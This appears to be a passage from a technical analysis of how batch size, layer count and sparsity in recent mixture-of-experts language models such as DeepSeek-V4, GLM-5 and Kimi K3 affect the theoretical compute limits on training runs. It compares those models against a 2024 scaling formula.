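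The table compares them with the baseline and with Covenant-72B, the dense model trained over the internet. The compute figures for the DeepSeek models assume 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which omits some of the compute used for attention.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Batch size in tokens | Layers | Batch size / layers | Sparsity factor | Limits relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
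| 2024 baseline | – | 4 million | 100 | 40,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10²³ | 6.6 million | 80 | 83,000 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 75.5 million | 43 | 1.8 million | 22 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 94.4 million | 61 | 1.5 million | 33 | 46 |

For Pro, the larger batch raises the limits about 560-fold, and the smaller number of layers raises them another 2.7-fold. The sparsity factor lowers them 33-fold, so the limits rise 46-fold overall.

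The factor of 88 for Flash is too favourable because it assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. Flash trained on about 113, which lowers the factor to about 16. Pro trained on about 21, so it fits the assumption almost exactly.

With Pro's batch size, depth and sparsity, the formula gives a utilization limit for H100s of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, and a latency wall of about 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10³¹. The new utilization limit is higher than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI expected power and chips to allow by 2030.

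However, a model at that limit would have about 500 trillion parameters, 300 times as many as Pro, and would probably need more layers. If depth followed the fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' models while the batch stayed at 94.4 million tokens, the limit would be only about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the batch also grew with the sixth root of compute, as in the 2024 baseline, the limit would be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

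The formula's assumption of one expert per token doesn't hold for these models either. Each layer of Pro has 384 small experts, of which each token uses six, plus one more expert that every token uses. DeepSeek wrote software that overlaps the communication between experts with computation, but this would be harder on a cluster of millions of chips.

### What the 2024 formula would have predicted

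A batch of 94.4 million tokens is less of a surprise than the comparison with 4 million suggests. The full baseline formula by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, in which batches grow with compute and sparsity, is

batch size = 2²² × √(sparsity factor) × (compute / 3 × 10²³)^(1/6).

For Pro, the formula gives 4.2 million × 5.7 × 1.8, or about 43 million tokens. DeepSeek's actual batch was 2.2 times as large, which by itself raises the limits almost fivefold. For Flash, the formula gives 28 million tokens, and the actual batch was 2.7 times as large.

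Two other rules give nearly the same prediction for Pro. The 0.47 law by Zhang and colleagues, which depends only on the amount of data, gives a critical batch size of 40 million tokens. DeepSeek's earlier rule for the batch size with the lowest loss gives 44 million. The three rules are based on different reasoning and diverge for larger runs, so their agreement here is partly a coincidence.

Models have become sparser than the 2024 paper predicted. Its simulation uses a sparsity factor of 8 for a model with a width of 12,288, based on what was believed about GPT-4, and scales the factor in proportion to width. For Pro, which has a width of 7,168, that would give a factor of about 5, but the actual factor is 33.

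### Depth follows the parameters in use

Hoffmann and colleagues' models were dense, so the fit to their depths doesn't determine whether to count all of a sparse model's parameters or only those each token uses. The next table shows the results for both counts. It adds two models from *GLM-5* as well as Kimi K3, which its developer describes in the model card as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

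| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Actual layers | Layers predicted from the total | Layers predicted from those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 92 | 116 | 60 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 78 | 141 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 109 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 174 | 68 |
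| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 202 | 83 |

For four of the five models, the number of parameters in use gives a much better prediction. GLM-4.5 is the exception, and its developer changed that shape in GLM-5, which has twice as many total parameters but 14 fewer layers, and a width of 6,144 instead of 5,120. Having fewer layers raises the limits by a factor of 1.4, while the higher sparsity lowers them by a factor of 1.7. GLM-5 would therefore need a batch about 10 percent larger than GLM-4.5's to have the same limits.

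Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and three fewer layers, but it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether developers can keep depth near 100 layers in models that use trillions of parameters for each token.

The number of layers also doesn't include all of the serial work. In DeepSeek-V4, four parallel vectors carry each token's information from layer to layer, and a small matrix mixes them. To keep training stable, the model rescales the matrix's columns and then its rows, 20 times in succession, so that each row and each column adds up to close to 1. The calculation is tiny, but it depends on the layer's input, so it adds to the steps that must run in sequence for every token.

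### Whether sparsity raises or lowers the limits

If the number of layers stays the same, sparsity raises the limits only if the batch grows faster than the square root of the sparsity factor. Kimi K3 has a sparsity factor of 27, so it would need batches of about 19 million tokens to match the dense baseline.

Larger batches may work in sparse models partly because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch, although the attention layers process all of it. In Pro, an expert receives on average 6/384 of the batch, or about 1.5 million tokens, which is less than the 4.2 million tokens that every weight in GPT-3 processes per step under the 2024 assumption.

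Another reason is that sparse models train on more data for the same compute. A dense compute-optimal model trained with Pro's compute would have about 284 billion parameters and 5.7 trillion tokens. Pro trained on 5.8 times as many tokens, which by the 0.47 law raises the critical batch size by a factor of 2.3, from about 17.5 million tokens to 40 million. Pro needs a factor of 5.7 to make up for its sparsity, so the experts themselves or a better optimizer would have to allow batches another 2.5 times larger.

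Pro's actual batch is 5.4 times the 17.5 million tokens for the dense model, so by this measure the benefit of sparsity roughly makes up for its disadvantages. The 2024 formula gives a more favourable result because it predicts a batch of only 7.5 million tokens for the dense model, which makes Pro's 12.6 times as large. The critical batch size of large dense models is still uncertain, so it is unclear which comparison is right.

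According to the fit, the dense model would have about 109 layers, compared with Pro's 61. Pro's smaller depth alone raises the limits by a factor of 3.2. Even if sparsity gives no net advantage in batch size, a sparse model with so few layers allows a larger run than the dense one.

Experiments on large batches in sparse models provide little evidence of how the useful batch size changes with sparsity. Khona and colleagues confirmed their large-batch results with 8-bit numbers, but their two models have sparsity factors of 10 and 9, too close together to show a trend. One of the models also combines attention with Mamba layers, which process text differently, so it differs from DeepSeek's in more than sparsity. To measure the effect of sparsity, researchers would have to find the critical batch size of several models that differ only in sparsity.

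### Muon at larger scale

Developers of several large open models have switched from AdamW to Muon. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights in both V4 models and kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the layer that turns tokens into vectors. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 also use Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced MuonClip, a variant that adds a safeguard against instability in attention. The developers used it to train a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss.

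Pro used about 200 times as much compute as the NVIDIA runs in which Khona and colleagues compared batch sizes. It therefore extends the evidence that Muon works with very large batches, but not the evidence that Muon makes them possible. *DeepSeek-V4* gives faster learning and greater stability as the reasons for choosing Muon.

Besides saving steps, the large batches may have helped DeepSeek reach a lower loss. Both V4 models started with small batches and increased them, and Flash trained with its largest batch most of the time. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the training, and Zhou and colleagues found a growing batch useful during this constant phase. They name DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen among the developers that use such a learning-rate schedule.

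Both V4 models had occasional loss spikes during training. The developers traced these to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One of their remedies was to have the router choose experts using weights from an earlier step, while the rest of the model used the newest weights. The training program switched this on only after a spike and later returned to normal training.

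A model with more than a trillion parameters can therefore tolerate some staleness in its router, at least for a while. Using a stale router doesn't shorten the serial chain, because each update still can't start until the previous one finishes. The remedy made training about 20 percent slower while it was active.

### Why a large batch need not be an efficient one

A developer's choice of batch size doesn't reveal how much data a smaller batch would have needed. If the 0.47 law is right and Pro's critical batch size was 40 million tokens, the actual batch was about 2.4 times the critical size. On the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their 1.2-billion-parameter model, such a batch needs about 25 percent more tokens than the critical one to reach the same loss. The finished model is consistent with DeepSeek accepting the extra tokens to keep more chips busy, but also with a critical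 batch size higher than the law predicts.

DeepSeek also didn't need to reduce the number of serial steps. At its largest batch size, Pro needs about 350,000 steps to process its data. With 61 layers, those steps form a chain of about 85 million matrix multiplications, which would take 13 minutes at 9 microseconds each. Pro's training compute was about 1/2,000 of the H100's utilization limit and 1/50 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

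Larger runs would be more informative, but their developers tend to publish less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in 2024 that they had to speculate about algorithms because the leading laboratories were becoming more secretive. They said their estimate would improve most with better information about the growth of critical batch sizes, the best ratio of width to depth and the behaviour of sparse models.
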